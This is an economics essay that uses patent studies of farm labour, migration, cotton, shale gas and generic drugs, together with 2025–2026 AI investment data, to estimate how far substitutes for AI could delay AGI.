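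The effect appeared almost at once, peaked three or four years after the exclusion, and was still there 15 to 20 years later. Inventors couldn't have designed many new harvesters within months, so some of the first patents were probably for machines they had almost finished. San thinks the shortage may simply have led them to complete or patent these. But such machines would have run out within a few years, so the later patents are better evidence that the shortage also led people to invent things they otherwise wouldn't have.

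Inventors don't seem to have done much before the programme ended. The government made Braceros less attractive from 1962 by raising the wage that farmers had to pay them, yet San found no significant rise in patenting for the exposed crops before 1965. Farm values also fell only after the programme ended, which he takes as a sign that the change was unexpected. For about 20 years, substitutes for AI such as smarter children could affect AI investment only through expectations, and this case doesn't support the idea that they would. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because inventors couldn't be sure how Congress would vote, whereas investors could see the children growing up.

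The kind of invention also fits the explanation, since inventors concentrated on the task for which farmers had lost the most workers. Harvesting took about half of the labour that an average crop needed, and San estimates that harvesting patents rose 3.1% for each percentage point in the share of foreign workers. The estimate is 0.9% for cultivating, which took about a quarter of the labour, and slightly negative for working the soil, which took about 15%. San can't distinguish either of these smaller effects from zero.

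Because San compares crops with each other, he would find an effect even if inventors had only moved from tobacco to lettuce, with no increase in total research. But his figures show almost no change in patents for the least exposed crops, so the extra work on lettuce and similar crops didn't come from those. It could still have come from outside farming. An engineer who designed a lettuce harvester in 1967 might otherwise have designed a lorry, and San's data don't include lorry patents.

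Farmers would still rather have had the workers. In states that had used Braceros, farms in the counties that depended on them most lost value relative to farms in less dependent counties, and didn't regain it. The new machines made up for only part of the loss.

### When workers arrive

The argument from substitutes depends on the opposite result, that more workers lead to less invention. We can't infer this simply by reversing what happened when the Bracero programme ended, because people don't forget how to build a machine when workers return. If the Braceros had come back in 1970, farmers could have hired them and sold their harvesters, but the patents would still have existed.

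There is regional evidence that labour supply affects the adoption of machines. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (2011), which San cites, found that areas with relatively few low-skilled workers adopted more advanced technology. It is by Ethan Lewis, one of the three economists who studied the Braceros. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014) found a similar response when Black workers left parts of the American South. But a factory that puts off buying a robot reduces research on robots only if the manufacturer notices the lost sale and cuts its research budget.

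Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, studied invention itself. Between 1990 and 2006, about 2.5 million ethnic Germans from Eastern Europe moved to Germany, a number equal to 6.7% of its workforce. They became citizens on arrival and could work immediately. Most had done manual work and took low-skilled jobs in Germany. The few with higher qualifications had trouble getting them recognised, and many also took jobs below their level.

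At first the arrivals chose where to live, and they preferred regions with many factory jobs. Firms in those regions are also the most likely to automate, which would hide any tendency of new workers to discourage automation. From 1996, most West German states instead assigned the arrivals to regions by fixed quotas, based on factors such as population and area. Those who moved away within three years lost their welfare benefits, so nearly everyone stayed.

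Danzer and colleagues compared 127 regions before and after the quotas began. They measured arrivals as a share of each region's low-skilled workforce, including the unemployed, and this share averaged 12.4%. They counted European patents by the inventor's address and used a computer program to classify each patent by its text. An automation patent had to describe a device or computer program that carries out a process independently, so a power drill that a worker has to hold wouldn't count.

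A 10% increase in the low-skilled workforce reduced the share of automation patents by about 3.3 percentage points. For the average region, which produced about 24 automation patents a year, that meant 2.5 fewer a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 6.2 points.

Other patents showed no clear change, so German firms seem to have done less research on automation without doing noticeably more on anything else. The economists also found a small fall in the total number of patents, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. But 2.5 patents is only about 3% of the 72 that an average region produced each year, so they could easily have missed a real fall of that size. For the argument from substitutes, it would be enough for people to leave AI research, whatever they did next.

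The effect was largest in the fourth year after the quotas began and moved back towards zero from the fifth. Some delay is expected, because most research projects take up to two years from their start to a patent application. The later fading is less encouraging for anyone hoping to slow a technology permanently. The effect may have faded because fewer ethnic Germans arrived each year, or because firms adapted to having more workers. In America, where the labour shortage lasted, the effect on patents also lasted.

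### Whose research changed

Danzer and colleagues also divided the automation patents by type of firm and invention. The table shows how a 10% increase in the low-skilled workforce changed each group's share of all patents. The last column gives that change as a percentage of the group's usual share.

| Automation patents | Usual share of all patents | Change in percentage points | Proportional change |
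|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing firms | 13.5% | −3.1 | −23% |
| Other firms | 9.2% | −0.5 | −6% |
| Large manufacturers | 11.7% | −2.6 | −22% |
| Small and medium manufacturers | 1.6% | −0.3 | −16% |
| Manufacturers' new processes | 6.4% | −1.7 | −26% |
| Manufacturers' new products | 7.2% | −1.4 | −20% |

The response came mainly from manufacturers, which employed many people in routine manual jobs. Danzer and colleagues think it came from firms that develop machines for their own factories. Such a firm notices immediately when hiring gets easier, while a firm that sells robots throughout Europe has little reason to care about workers in one German region. The researchers point out that the fall was concentrated in large firms and was greater for processes, which firms tend to use themselves, than for products, which they tend to sell.

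The figures support the first part of this explanation better than the second. Small manufacturers hold so few automation patents that their share couldn't have fallen by much, and in proportion they responded nearly as strongly as large ones. The responses for processes and products also differ little. None of the smaller effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups behaved differently.

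It would be useful to know whether the German result also holds for firms that sell the machines they invent, because AI developers mostly sell to other firms. If only firms that build machines for themselves respond to the local supply of workers, the result is little help in predicting how OpenAI would respond to a supply of cheap analysts. The American farms are a closer comparison in that respect, because a lettuce harvester could be sold to any lettuce grower in the country, and the end of the Bracero programme affected growers in many places at once.

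The new arrivals in Germany had no systematic effect on wages, perhaps because unions and regulation kept wages steady. They could still have made machines less valuable, even though the formula for the margin on AI labour seems to imply that a machine is worth as much as before if wages don't change. A factory that can't fill a post loses output, so it will pay more than the wage for a machine that does the job. An extra worker who accepts the usual wage prevents that loss. A substitute for AI could therefore reduce AI's payoff without being cheaper than the people already doing the work, if it was easier to get.

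Danzer and colleagues support this explanation by reporting that the effect appeared only in regions with a tight labour market, where workers are scarce. However, in the notes to their results, they define a tight labour market as one with above-median unemployment, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. If the notes are correct, automation research fell most where workers were already easier to find. The difference between the two groups of regions is also not statistically significant. A separate comparison, in which high-wage regions responded more than low-wage ones, fits the explanation better.

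### Wages, ageing and a contrary case

Danzer and colleagues cite two other studies of this question. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) looked at changes in wages instead of numbers of workers, and found that firms invent more automation when wages rise. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found more automation research in countries whose populations were ageing rapidly. Ageing is a useful comparison because it affects whole countries and is predictable decades ahead. It also suggests that demand for AI will increase in many countries as workers retire, so a substitute for AI would first have to make up for the workers who leave.

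Doran and Yoon (2020), by contrast, found that the arrival of many low-skilled immigrants in the United States in the early twentieth century increased the overall rate of invention. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a larger population buys more goods, which encourages inventions of every kind, while a larger workforce discourages the ones that replace workers. Immigrants may also invent things themselves. San regards the Braceros as a better test of labour supply alone, since they came for a season and then went home. The ethnic Germans stayed and spent their wages in Germany, yet Danzer and colleagues found no rise in other kinds of patent.

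Smarter people would resemble permanent immigrants more than Braceros, because they would buy things, start companies and do research. San notes that most studies of immigration and invention concern highly skilled immigrants and treat them as inventors. A lettuce picker is unlikely to design a harvester, so the evidence from pickers and factory workers measures only the part of the effect that favours the argument from substitutes.

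### From harvesters to AI

With that reservation, the two patent studies give a rough idea of how sensitive invention is to the supply of workers. In Germany, 10% more low-skilled workers led to about 10% fewer automation patents, an elasticity of roughly −1. On American farms, losing 10% of the seasonal workforce led to about 39% more harvesting patents. If gaining workers had the opposite effect, 10% more workers would have reduced those patents by 28%.

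One reason for the difference is that San counts only machines for the exact work the Braceros did, while the German figure covers every kind of automation, including much that does work no factory worker could do. Neither number is a wage elasticity, because Clemens and colleagues found no measurable change in farm wages and Danzer and colleagues found none in German wages.

By the earlier formula, if the inputs to AI research grow fivefold a year, permanently cutting them by a tenth delays AGI by about three and a half weeks, and cutting them by 28% delays it by about two and a half months. Such a cut would require 10% more workers in everything AI is expected to do. The calculation assumes that research inputs fall by the same proportion as patents, which is only a guess. If a firm gives up its least promising projects first, its spending could fall by more than its patents.

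AI also differs from these machines in ways that should weaken the response. The German workers arrived in particular regions and the Braceros disappeared from particular crops, so economists could measure the effects. A general AI model is sold almost everywhere and can do many kinds of work, so its developer would hardly notice a change of that size in one region or trade. For the same reason, nobody could repeat San's method by comparing AI models made for accountants with those made for lawyers if both professions use the same model.

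Research on harvesters is also easy to discourage because a harvester is built for a particular crop. If lettuce growers have plenty of pickers, an inventor can't sell them a lettuce harvester, and tobacco growers have no use for it. The inventor may then turn to something other than farm machines. But an AI developer who loses one market can sell the same general model in another, so the loss might change the direction of research without delaying AGI.

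Designing farm machinery was also a small business compared with AI. Individuals owned more than 60% of the harvesting patents in San's sample in 1948, and still nearly 40% in 1985. An inventor working alone can stop when sales prospects are disappointing, while a company that has already bought the chips for its next AI model has a stronger reason to finish it. However, a company that has to raise billions depends more on what outside investors expect to earn, which could make AI research more sensitive to its payoff.

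The inventions in the German and Bracero studies predate the present kind of AI. San's patents end in 1985 and the German ones in 2006, and none of the results described here measures investment in AI research or the pace of its progress. Danzer and colleagues note that automation has since spread to a growing range of mental work. Their results show that firms can respond when workers who do physical jobs become easier to hire, but firms might respond differently when a program can do the work at almost no extra cost per task. A harvester costs money for every field it clears, so a modest fall in the cost of picking by hand can make it unprofitable. An AI system that costs very little to run would still be much cheaper than the people it replaces, even if their pay fell by half.

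San applies his results to AI. If plentiful labour discourages the invention of machines that replace workers, he argues, then AI will slow its own development, because the people it puts out of work will add to the supply of labour and push down wages. He expects this to limit both the long-run growth of AI and the unemployment it causes.

For this to happen, the people who lose their jobs must be able to do the work that developers want to automate next. A translator who loses work to AI might become a receptionist, which would make automating reception desks slightly less worthwhile. But AGI as usually defined could do both jobs and whatever job she took next, so each move would put her back in competition with the same system. She could reduce the system's payoff only by working for less than employers would otherwise pay for it.

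## Cotton, shale gas and generic drugs: when a rival product redirects research

Narrow AI tools, the substitute that could reach the market soonest, are products rather than workers. When a product gains customers, inventors have more reason to improve it, so it can become a stronger rival.

### Machines for Indian cotton

In 1860 British mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and in 1862 India supplied 74% of Britain's cotton imports. But India couldn't replace all the lost American cotton, and the mills' output fell by as much as half.

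Indian cotton was also hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the gins that removed seeds from American cotton cut the Indian fibres short. Traders often added dirt or salt water to make the bales heavier. In a 2014 manuscript, the economist Walker Hanlon estimates that mills at first wasted 22% of their Indian cotton by weight, compared with 9.6% of their other cotton. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) studies how inventors responded.

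Three kinds of machine dealt with these faults: gins, carding machines that removed dirt, and machines that loosened and beat the compressed cotton. He compared British patents for these machines from 1855 to 1876 with patents for 19 other kinds of preparing and spinning machinery. Patents for the other 19 show roughly what would have happened to textile patents without the shortage. San's comparison of American crops works in much the same way.

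During the war, the three kinds of machine had about 3.1 times as many patents as the comparison predicts. Because only three kinds were affected, this could have been luck, so Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three kinds from the 22. Hardly any gave an effect as large. The result also narrowly passes a much stricter test. Owners paid to renew fewer than a fifth of patents after three years, and among those patents the estimated effect is larger but less certain.

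Other records suggest that the patents led to working machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer that had apparently made no gins before the war, went through four designs in about four years. By Hanlon's rough calculation, the share of Indian cotton wasted in the mills had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–1868, while waste from other cotton had hardly changed.

Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as one would expect when it was suddenly much more plentiful by comparison. Surprisingly, its relative price began to recover in October 1862, returned to its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed there or higher into the 1870s, although Indian cotton was still unusually plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the quantities were too small to interest inventors, and their relative prices mostly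 stayed low.

Acemoglu's theory allows for such a price recovery if the elasticity of substitution is above 2, because the new machines then make the plentiful material much more useful. Estimates for Indian and American cotton range from 1.96 to more than 5.5, which is too imprecise to settle whether the theory fits. Hanlon also can't rule out that manufacturers found improvements just by building more machines for Indian cotton. In addition, the price began to recover while many of the machines were still new. Hanlon explains this by noting that merchants could store cotton for up to a year and could see that better machines were coming.

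Inventors strengthened the rival, which is encouraging for the argument from substitutes. Without the new machines, American growers could have charged a larger premium for whatever they still exported. If buyers turned from AI to an alternative, inventors might similarly improve that alternative, and AI developers would lose more of their payoff than they would have lost to its first version.

But Indian cotton had been on sale for years before inventors turned to it, and they did so only when a blockade cut off the better product. The blockade resembles a ban on AI more than it resembles a substitute that wins customers on its merits. If the comparison holds, a pause in AI development is more likely to lead to better substitutes than to result from them.

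The pause would probably redirect research only if inventors expected it to last. In August 1862 *The Economist* wrote that Southern cotton might remain scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever", because the war had badly disrupted farming. Many people also doubted that the South could produce as much without slavery. Inventors nevertheless lost interest soon after the war. The three kinds of machine went from 4–6% of the patents in Hanlon's comparison to more than 15%, then back to 6% by 1867.

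The inventors could also respond quickly because some of the work was easy. Patents for carding machines rose first, since many covered small changes to existing equipment, while patents for gins peaked two or three years into the war. Narrow software might improve at a similar speed, but brain emulation and genetic selection would take longer.

### Cheap gas and clean energy

Natural gas is a closer parallel to the hope that a good-enough substitute would postpone AGI. Horizontal drilling and fracking (breaking up rock with high-pressure fluid) increased American shale gas production more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. Burning gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning coal, so many people welcomed gas as a stopgap until wind and solar power were ready.

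Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues argue in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2024) that shale gas held back the clean-energy technology it was supposed to lead to. Renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. Over the same period, the number of patents American inventors filed for clean energy, including nuclear power and biofuels, fell from 2,955 to 860. Clean-energy patents also fell relative to fossil-fuel patents in Canada, France and Germany.

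To estimate how much gas prices contributed to this, the economists compared 32 countries between 1978 and 2016. Among domestic inventors, a 1% lower gas price was associated with a ratio of clean to fossil-fuel patents about 0.25% lower two years later. Gas cost half as much relative to coal in 2011–2015 as in the previous five years. By that estimate, halving the price of gas would lower the ratio by about 16%. The American ratio fell by about 31%, from 1.47 to 1.02, so other causes may explain about half of the decline. But the estimate leaves out any response that inventors everywhere had to worldwide changes in gas prices, so the true effect could be larger.

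Acemoglu and colleagues treat the result as a correlation. Cheap Chinese solar panels may have discouraged American inventors, but patents for wind power fell as well. Inventors may also have run short of easy improvements.

### How a stopgap can become permanent

In their model, a fixed number of researchers choose between clean energy and fossil-fuel power plants. They go wherever they expect to earn more, but the more of them work in one field, the more often they chase the same ideas. The numbers in each field settle where

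clean researchers / fossil researchers = (clean revenue / fossil plant revenue)^(1/ψ)

Here ψ measures how much researchers in the same field get in each other's way, and fossil plant revenue excludes fuel costs. The economists set ψ at 0.5, so the revenue ratio is squared. If clean energy's relative revenue falls by 10%, its relative number of researchers falls by 19% and its relative number of inventions by 10%. Cheap gas shifts research this way because power companies sell more electricity from gas, which makes better gas plants more valuable.

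The effect then builds on itself, because inventions make a field more productive, which brings it more customers and so more researchers. If clean energy is productive enough at the start, nearly all research eventually goes there, and if it isn't, nearly all goes to fossil fuels. Cheap gas raises the level that clean energy must reach. A country whose clean energy was above the old level but is below the new one never switches, which the economists call a fossil-fuel trap.

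They fitted the model to the American electricity industry and doubled the productivity of gas extraction. Emissions from electricity fell by 4.5% at first, but from 2023 they were higher than they would have been without the boom, and by 2100 they were 30–35% higher. In the model, the United States fell into the trap under the energy policies of 2006–2020 but escaped it if the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy subsidies were permanent. Even with those subsidies, the boom still reduced clean-energy research for decades. Congress cut much of that support in July 2025.

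The economists find that the boom permanently diverts research from clean energy only if gas and coal extraction keeps improving fairly quickly. If it improves slowly, fuel becomes expensive and researchers eventually turn to clean energy anyway, so the boom only delays the change. A substitute for AI would likewise have to keep improving to hold AGI back for long. Gas has at least stayed cheap in America. In *How Much Has Shale Gas Saved U.S. Consumers?*, Davis (2026) compares American prices with those in Europe and Japan and estimates that American customers saved $3.1–4.3 trillion between 2007 and 2025.

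Lindequist and Selent (2025), in *Did shale gas green the U.S. economy?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about gas. They compared the United States with a synthetic control, a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the boom, and found that the boom cut yearly greenhouse gas emissions per person by 7.5% and sped up the move to renewable energy between 2007 and 2019. Both studies may be right, because power companies can build more wind farms with existing turbines while inventors do less work on better ones. But if using renewable technology also improves it, the long delay in Acemoglu and colleagues' model becomes less likely.

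Gas may help renewable energy because a gas plant can start up quickly when the wind drops. Acemoglu and colleagues tried a version of their model that includes such plants, and cheap gas still reduced clean-energy research under reasonable assumptions.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Gas became cheaper than clean power, but substitutes for AI would mostly narrow AI's advantage. In the model's figures for 2006–2010, electricity cost about $78 per megawatt-hour from gas and $73 from clean sources. Halving the fuel cost would bring gas down to about $47. The AI system in the office example costs $20,000 a year to run, so the analyst's work would have to cost less than $13,000 a year to undercut it by the same proportion.

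The trap also favours whichever technology already has the customers and the researchers. Before the boom, fossil fuels produced about three times as much American electricity as clean sources did. AI has far more money and researchers than brain emulation or intelligence amplification, so the feedback that kept clean energy small would tend to keep those substitutes small too. Narrow AI tools start from a better position because they already sell. But their sales can pay for general models, as Microsoft's and Anthropic's coding assistants show, whereas a better gas turbine does little for solar panels.

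Acemoglu and colleagues also assume a fixed number of researchers, so anyone who works on fossil-fuel plants can't work on clean energy. But AI companies can raise more money and hire people from other fields. The model's inventors care only about current profits, so a substitute that is still 20 years away has no effect on their research.

Governments could also undo the effect. In the model, the best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy of about 70% for clean-energy research, and the gas boom raises that subsidy by 25 percentage points in its early decades. A government that wanted AGI for military reasons could likewise subsidize developers' research to make up for what they lost to a substitute.

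### Old drugs against new ones

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell copies, called generics, at a much lower price. Generics also compete with new drugs for the same illness. Suppose a pill for high blood pressure falls from $100 a month to $5. A company with a new pill that is worth $20 a month more to patients could have charged $120 before, but can now charge only $25. If the new pill were worth $1,000 more, its price would fall from $1,100 to $1,005, which is less than a tenth. Cheap substitutes should therefore discourage small improvements much more than large ones. By the same reasoning, they should discourage work on AGI relatively little, because AGI would be a very large improvement on most of what could compete with it.

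Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2022), in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, find strong evidence that drug companies moved new projects away from illnesses that generics already treated well. In an earlier version of the paper, *Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose*, a 10% rise in generic penetration (roughly the share of a market that generics hold) for a group of illnesses was associated with a fall of about 8% in early-stage research on those illnesses. For novel drugs the fall was about 6%, which is at least in the direction that the pill example suggests.

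Generics may be most common where researchers have already found the easiest drugs. If so, research there would have declined even without generics. Branstetter and colleagues therefore adjust for scientific opportunity and for what each company is good at. They also report that the effect varied between groups of illnesses in line with how easily generics could replace branded drugs.

*Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose* reports that drug development as a whole increased over the period. Companies also shifted their research from chemical drugs to biologics, which are made in living cells and are harder to copy.

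### How sensitive drug research is to its market

The generic-drug result doesn't directly measure how research responds to lost revenue. If generics grew from 50% to 55% of a market, branded drugs would lose a tenth of their sales, and an 8% fall in research would mean an elasticity of about 0.8. If generics grew from 80% to 88%, branded drugs would lose 40% of their sales, and the same 8% fall would mean an elasticity of only about 0.16.

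Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, measured how market size itself affects the number of new drugs. They used changes in the American population, such as the ageing of a large generation, which enlarges the market for older people's drugs regardless of scientific discoveries. In their January 2004 draft, a 1% larger market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs. The figure in the published article is 6% with generics included, as quoted in Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation* (2017).

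An elasticity of 5 can't hold for large changes, since halving a market would then eliminate 97% of its new drugs. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer methods and data and found a much lower elasticity of 0.23. It estimates that each new drug requires an additional $2.5 billion of revenue on average. That is plausible, because about half of the revenue goes on making and distributing the drug, and developing one costs $800 million to $1 billion.

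The two elasticities imply very different delays for AI. In the earlier example of contract checking, a substitute cut the payoff to AI by 44%, which delayed AGI by 4.4 months if the elasticity was 1 and research inputs grew fivefold a year. The delay would be one month with Dubois and colleagues' elasticity and 22 months with Acemoglu and Linn's, assuming that spending on AI research responds to a lower payoff as the number of new drugs does. The lower elasticity seems the better guide to a fall this large, but even the higher one gives a delay of less than two years.

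### Whether research shrank or moved

The table compares the three rivals with the products they competed against.

| Rival product | How close a substitute it was | How long the effect lasted | What happened to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cotton | Usable for cheaper cloth, but wasteful until the machines improved | About six years for patents, a decade or more for prices | Grew for Indian cotton, with no sign of growth in other textile machinery |
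| Shale gas | Produced the same electricity more cheaply | At least until 2016 in the patents, and for decades in the model | Fell for clean energy; the model assumes that it moved to fossil fuels |
| Generic drugs | Copies of old drugs, and partial rivals to new ones | Probably for as long as generics keep their market | Moved to other illnesses and to biologics, while total development grew |

A closer substitute seems to have had a stronger effect, at least among drugs, where research fell most when generics could easily replace the branded product. The effect lasted only as long as the rival product had an advantage. Inventors lost interest in Indian cotton within two years of the end of the war, whereas gas has stayed cheap and generics stay on the market.

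None of these cases shows an industry doing less research overall because customers had a cheaper alternative. The number of clean-energy patents did fall steeply, so research in one field can shrink, but AGI would be delayed only if people and money left the work that leads to it. The drug companies' move to biologics suggests how AI developers might respond to a partial substitute. If cheap programs could read X-rays or check contracts, developers could concentrate on systems that work without supervision on many kinds of task, which those programs can't do. A good-enough tool could therefore lower the financial return on AI as a whole and still send more research towards AGI. Aguirre considers highly capable systems of that kind the most dangerous.

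## The AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026: what the money responds to

In 2026 the money for AI came from customers, investors, and large technology companies that also earn money from advertising, shopping and cloud computing. Customers can stop buying AI within a month if they find something cheaper, but investors and technology companies may keep paying for years because they are betting on what AI will earn later.

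### Who pays

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because investors held notes they could swap for shares, and the notes gained value as the company did. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded its revenue, was only $693 million.

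OpenAI's accounts are still private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) takes its third-quarter revenue figure of $10 billion from one unnamed person, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) takes its operating loss figure from an unnamed source. For both laboratories, the operating costs in the table are revenue plus the reported operating loss.

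| | Period in 2026 | Money coming in | Money going out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July–September | $17.0 billion in revenue | $17.5 billion in operating costs | Company figures |
| OpenAI | July–September | $10 billion in revenue | $20.9 billion in operating costs, without pay in shares | Unnamed sources |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | January–September | $498 billion in cash from operations | $496.7 billion in capital spending | Company accounts |

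On these figures, customers covered about 97% of Anthropic's costs and 48% of OpenAI's. Anthropic spent twice its revenue on computing alone in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by the time the company filed its accounts, it had raised $141 billion and held $131 billion. Most of the money from investors was therefore still available to pay for future computing.

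The four technology companies nearly doubled their nine-month capital spending in a year, from $257.4 billion to $496.7 billion, while their operating cash flow grew by only 24%. These figures come from a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. Alphabet and Meta freed up some of the money by stopping share buybacks, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same nine months of 2025. The four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion in bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

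In the third quarter Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Capital spending by the three companies and Microsoft was $207 billion that quarter, nearly eight times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because data centres last for years and serve many other customers. Amazon's cloud business alone had sales of $46 billion.

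Some investors also sell to the laboratories they invest in. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on computing power from that company. If the cloud company makes a 30% profit on those sales, the investment costs it $7 billion. A substitute would then have to reduce the laboratory's prospects further before the cloud company stopped investing.

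### Does selling AI pay for better AI?

Two readers of Grace's essay argued about this in December 2022 in the comments on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a forum post that shared the essay. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, had written that restraining deployment (releasing AI systems to users) isn't necessarily the same as slowing AI down. Seo Sanghyeon thought it would slow AI down, because companies that released less would get less funding and improve their best systems more slowly. Seo asked which step of this reasoning Brundage rejected. The answer also matters for the argument from substitutes, because a substitute reduces sales too.

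Brundage replied that progress was only loosely tied to deployment of the most powerful systems. Computing had become cheaper, he said, mostly because of general progress in semiconductors, demand from video games, and simpler AI products such as speech recognition. Decisions to hire researchers and buy more computing depended only somewhat on sales of the strongest models. DeepMind, for example, had been useful to its owner, Google, through work such as speech synthesis, and people described it as a long-term investment that didn't need immediate revenue. He said more than once that all this might change.

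This has changed for Anthropic, whose model sales now cover nearly all its costs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) come close to Seo's view. They expect that if progress still depends on more computing, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow the growth of revenue and of computing. But they note that investors finance most of what laboratories spend, based on their expectations. This is still true of OpenAI, while Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. Brundage's answer therefore holds best for companies with a large business outside AI.

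Sales fund AI research directly and also help companies attract investors. Companies use fast-growing revenue to justify their spending and valuations, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) points out. A substitute that took customers away would weaken both sources of funding.

### A much cheaper rival

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's own service charged $2.19 per million tokens the model generated, compared with $60 for o1. The company had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, used $5.6 million worth of computing, not counting earlier experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.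 Investors apparently feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips.

The developers raised their spending plans instead. Three days before the fall, Meta had announced capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025, and it kept to that plan afterwards. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. By October the three companies had raised their combined plans by another fifth. The four largest spenders invested more in the first nine months of 2025 than in all of 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their 2024 total at about $250 billion.

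This is evidence about the effects of cheaper AI, and only indirectly about substitutes for AI labour. In the earlier contract-checking example, a better method that cut the computing cost from $5 to $1 would raise the seller's margin from $45 to $49, whereas the $30 substitute lowered it to $25. DeepSeek published its main methods, so American developers could use them to reduce their own costs. Cheaper AI may also attract enough new customers to make up for the lower price. OpenAI said in 2026 that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased their use, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

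DeepSeek did resemble a substitute in one respect, because a nearly free rival limits what other developers can charge. Judging by their announcements, none of the large companies cut its spending plans in response. But nobody knows what they would have spent without DeepSeek, and demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

Share prices again moved much more than spending plans in the autumn of 2026. In early October, prospective buyers put Anthropic's value at up to $2 trillion. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, they were discussing a value of $1.2–1.3 trillion. Fitzgerald's figures show that the four technology companies hardly changed their 2026 spending plans over the third quarter. Where a company gave a range, the table uses its midpoint.

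| Capital spending planned for 2026 | Plan in October | Change since July | Change since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Google | $200 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Meta | $140 billion | Up $2.5 billion | Up $15 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Down $5 billion | Up by as much as $30 billion, from an estimate |

Companies made their October plans before the worst day on the stock market, and by then they had probably ordered most of the year's equipment. Plans for 2027 will be a better test. Microsoft made its small cut because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Such shortages can hide the effect of a lower payoff. If companies want to spend $900 billion but can get only $740 billion worth of equipment, a substitute that reduces the amount they want to spend by 15%, to $765 billion, would not change how much they spend.

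### A prize larger than present sales

Developers also spend on systems they can't yet sell. Anthropic's initial public offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were mostly paying for expected growth.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $70 billion from ordinary products over the next few years. It also thinks it has a 5% chance of building an AGI that would earn it $5 trillion, which adds $250 billion to the expected payoff. A substitute that halves the earnings from ordinary products, as cheap analysts or good office software might, reduces the total from $320 billion to $285 billion, or by 11%. To halve the total, a substitute would also have to compete with AGI in most of the work that AGI could do.

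These numbers are invented, and no company publishes its own. But the more a developer's plans depend on AGI, the less its spending will respond to competition with its current products.

### The fear of falling behind

Grace reports an objection to slowing AI from the writer Scott Alexander, who worried that a campaign for slower progress would mainly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so others would develop advanced AI first. Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. A substitute for AI partly avoids this problem because it makes AI less valuable to every competitor at once.

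Rivalry doesn't in itself make companies indifferent to a lower payoff. Suppose two companies compete for a payoff V, and each one's chance of winning it equals its share of their combined spending. If one spends x and the other y, the first chooses x to maximize

V × x/(x + y) − x

When both do this, each spends V/4. Without a rival, either company could get the whole payoff by spending almost nothing. But if a substitute halves V, both companies halve their spending, so the elasticity is still 1.

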